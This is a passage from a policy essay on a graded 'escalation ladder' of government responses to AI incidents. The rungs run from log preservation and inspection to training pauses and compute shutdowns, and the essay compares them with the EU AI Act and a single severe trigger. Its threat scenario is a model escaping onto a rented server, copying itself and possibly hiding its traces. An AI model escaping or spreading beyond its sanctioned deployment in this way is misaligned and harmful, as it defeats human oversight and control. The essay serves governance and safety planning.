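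A pause in training requires evidence that the next model is dangerous. One model's escape might prove this if both models had learned from the same faulty training environment, but the escape alone does not. The widest shutdown depends on whether copies of the escaped model are still spreading. Each rung therefore has its own factual test, and its response addresses the danger that the test reveals.

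The agency should draw the experts at random from a standing list. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests random assignment to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluators. Random selection would also make it harder for a faction to prepare attacks on particular experts.

### How the design affects disputes

The first two rungs place very little burden on developers, so developers have little reason to dispute them. A company that preserves its logs can still argue later that nothing happened, and if it was right, nobody has to undo anything. These rungs also produce the evidence needed for the later ones. Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes and mines suggests that a friendly start helps. Inspectors who arrived like tough law enforcers learned little, while those who seemed cooperative often got tip-offs from staff.

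The notification deadline has to be short. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which is long enough to settle on the most convenient account. Its definition of such an incident would also miss some escapes. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt, but if an agent had installed a different, freely available model on the server, the developer might have nothing to report. The ladder's first trigger covers both cases.

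Requiring fresh proof for each step makes the early rungs less contentious, as the earlier calculation showed. Using different experts for the fourth rung also helps, because those who restricted the model have a reputation to protect and might treat a pause as confirmation that they were right.

Automatic expiry limits how much a developer can lose from one finding. It also removes the fear of an open-ended response, which seems to have contributed to the Obama administration's reluctance to call Egypt's coup a coup. To extend a response, the agency would have to meet the standard of proof again with current evidence. A developer could stall until the response expired, so the clock should stop whenever a developer withholds evidence.

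A shorter response can also justify a lower standard of proof. If the response costs the same whether or not the alarm is real, the earlier formula simplifies to the cost of the response divided by the harm it prevents. A seven-day shutdown that costs 75 and prevents harm of 100 is justified if the alarm is at least 75% likely to be real. A three-day shutdown would cost about 32, so the threshold falls to about 32%, provided that three days are enough to contain the copies or find the evidence for an extension.

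Compensation is most valuable to developers that believe an alarm is false. Suppose a pause costs a developer 400, the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the alarm is false, and a fund repays three-quarters of losses from false alarms. The developer's expected loss falls from 400 to 160. If supporters' gain stays at 100, opponents' effort in the contest model falls from 64 to 38, and the probability of certification rises from 0.2 to 0.38. A developer that knows the alarm is real expects no compensation and has as much reason to dispute the alarm as before.

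Compensation would also create a dispute over whether the alarm was false, but that dispute would take place after the response had ended, when delay no longer keeps a dangerous model running. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for the fund. Rivals would then have a reason to argue that the alarm was real, which would balance the developer's reason to argue that it was false. The fund should repay only part of the loss, so that developers still try to avoid causing alarms, and should pay nothing to a company that hid evidence.

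Penalties for obstruction have to outweigh the benefit of staying silent. If a developer loses 40 on average by reporting an incident, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught if it stays silent, its total loss when caught must exceed 160. The mining study suggests that a large penalty will achieve little without enough inspections to make discovery likely.

A penalty that large will itself attract disputes, so the rule should define obstruction by events that are easy to check, such as a missed deadline, a deleted log or a refusal to let an inspector in. It could also let the certifier count missing evidence against the company that withheld it. Developers would then have less reason to refuse access, although inspectors would need to keep trade secrets confidential.

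### How the ladder compares with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already contains something like the lower rungs of an escalation ladder. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents leave questions open or if it is investigating a systemic risk. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert.

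| Rung | Closest power in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1. Preserve logs and notify | Incident reports; requests for information |
| 2. Outside inspection | Evaluation of the model |
| 3. Restrict the model | Mitigation measures; restriction, withdrawal or recall from the market |
| 4. Pause large training runs | No explicit power |
| 5. Shut down compute more widely | No explicit power |

The Act lets the Commission choose whether to take steps that the ladder requires. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission may ask for mitigation measures. Because an unfavourable evaluation does not automatically lead to such a request, a provider has less to fear from one. This discretion also lets the Commission put off a difficult decision, as the State Department could under the American coup law.

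The Act's standards of proof do not clearly rise with the severity of the measure. The "serious and substantiated" test applies to mitigation measures, while the Commission can restrict or recall a model when "necessary and appropriate". A provider facing a recall could therefore easily dispute what the Commission had to prove.

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They cover breaches of the main duties as well as misleading answers and refusals to give access, so they resemble the ladder's penalties for obstruction. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A developer might risk a fine that large to avoid a long halt before a share sale.

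The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A provider whose unreleased model escaped during a test could accept the facts and still argue that the Act did not apply. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, so by early December it was too early to tell how they would work in an emergency.

Anthropic's framework offers American legislators a more restrictive design. In one version, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not rely on its own assessment of the danger, and it might have to sue to get a remedy. For imminent catastrophes, the framework suggests provisional orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. Those limits would make it harder to accuse the agency of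 bias. But in the case of the rented server, the model could spread while the agency waited for an evaluator's report.

### The case for a single severe trigger

An escalation ladder works only if warnings arrive before the disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments cannot count on this, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities. The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations in advance, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control both how people run it and any further training, which requires much more intrusive checks.

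Progress can also jump. The proposal cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, sets an early warning at the point where AI doubles the pace of a developer's software progress, because he considers a tripling dangerous. He admits that this warning would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, and adds a second one based on which research tasks a model can do alone.

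Even Ostrom allowed that one violation could sometimes do so much harm that everyone had to comply. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, farmers were so tempted to break the dikes and take water that all the adult men patrolled together every night.

The ladder therefore needs a rule for skipping rungs. If there is evidence that copies are spreading, the head of the agency could immediately order any response for three days, under the lower standard of proof for short responses. A judge would review the order during that time, and it would lapse after three days unless the agency met the normal standard. The rule has to be narrow, because if developers thought that any notification might lead straight to a shutdown, they would fight a notification as hard as they would fight a shutdown.

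Skipping rungs does not help if the model hides its traces, if the first visible sign comes after its copies are beyond reach, or if the model becomes dangerous during training without causing an incident. For those dangers, the case for a limit set in advance is much stronger than the case for a ladder.

The size of the possible loss matters too. The proposal treats even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. If the loss from a halt is set at 300 and the loss it prevents at a million, the simplified formula justifies a halt at a probability of 0.03%. Almost any suspicion would meet that standard, so a ladder would only waste time. But an agency that halted training at every suspicion would in effect have imposed a permanent halt. Anyone who accepts these figures has good reason to ask for a permanent halt openly, as the proposal does, instead of making the halt depend on certifying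 an emergency.

A standing limit and a ladder can work together. The limit applies without anyone having to declare an emergency, so factions cannot block it by denying that an incident occurred, although they could still dispute how much computing power a training run used. The ladder would handle incidents involving models below the limit. The proposal already uses gradual steps elsewhere, since it would start with transparency measures, build up to the full agreement, and enforce that agreement first through diplomacy and sanctions. It acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

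Developers could try to stay just below each rung, as working groups on hunger seem to have kept areas just below the 20% cut-off. A ladder has more cut-offs to exploit than a single trigger, but staying below each one saves less. If a single trigger costs a developer 400, staying below it saves 400. If the third rung of a ladder costs 100 and the fourth costs 400, staying just below the fourth saves 300. That is still a strong temptation, so evasion would probably be worst just below the fourth rung, the pause in training. Unannounced inspections and counting several small incidents together would help.

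People could also start to ignore frequent low-level alarms. At a standard of 5%, about 19 out of every 20 borderline notifications would be false. If the agency announced each one, the public would soon stop paying attention, and inspectors might grow careless. The agency could keep the first rung confidential and publish only totals, then raise the standard if most notifications proved worthless. These measures would not fully protect inspectors from fatigue. But frequent use would show whether the logs, contact lists and inspection teams worked, whereas a single severe trigger might get its first real test during a catastrophe.

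Mild steps can also take the place of necessary ones. An official who has restricted one model can claim to have acted, and may find that easier than confronting a developer over its training runs. Nielsen and Parker's finding that the agency rarely escalated makes this a realistic concern. Legislators can make the same substitution when they write the rules. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends matching regulation to today's dangers and leaving more aggressive measures for later, but also notes that Congress can take several years to act. If the top rungs still need a new law when the emergency comes, officials will effectively have only the first three to use.

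Legislators should therefore define every rung in advance and set a date by which the certifier must escalate, extend or end the response and publish the reasons. A deadline would prevent the kind of silence that followed the coup in Egypt, but the certifier could still decide, on time and with plausible reasons, that the milder step was enough.
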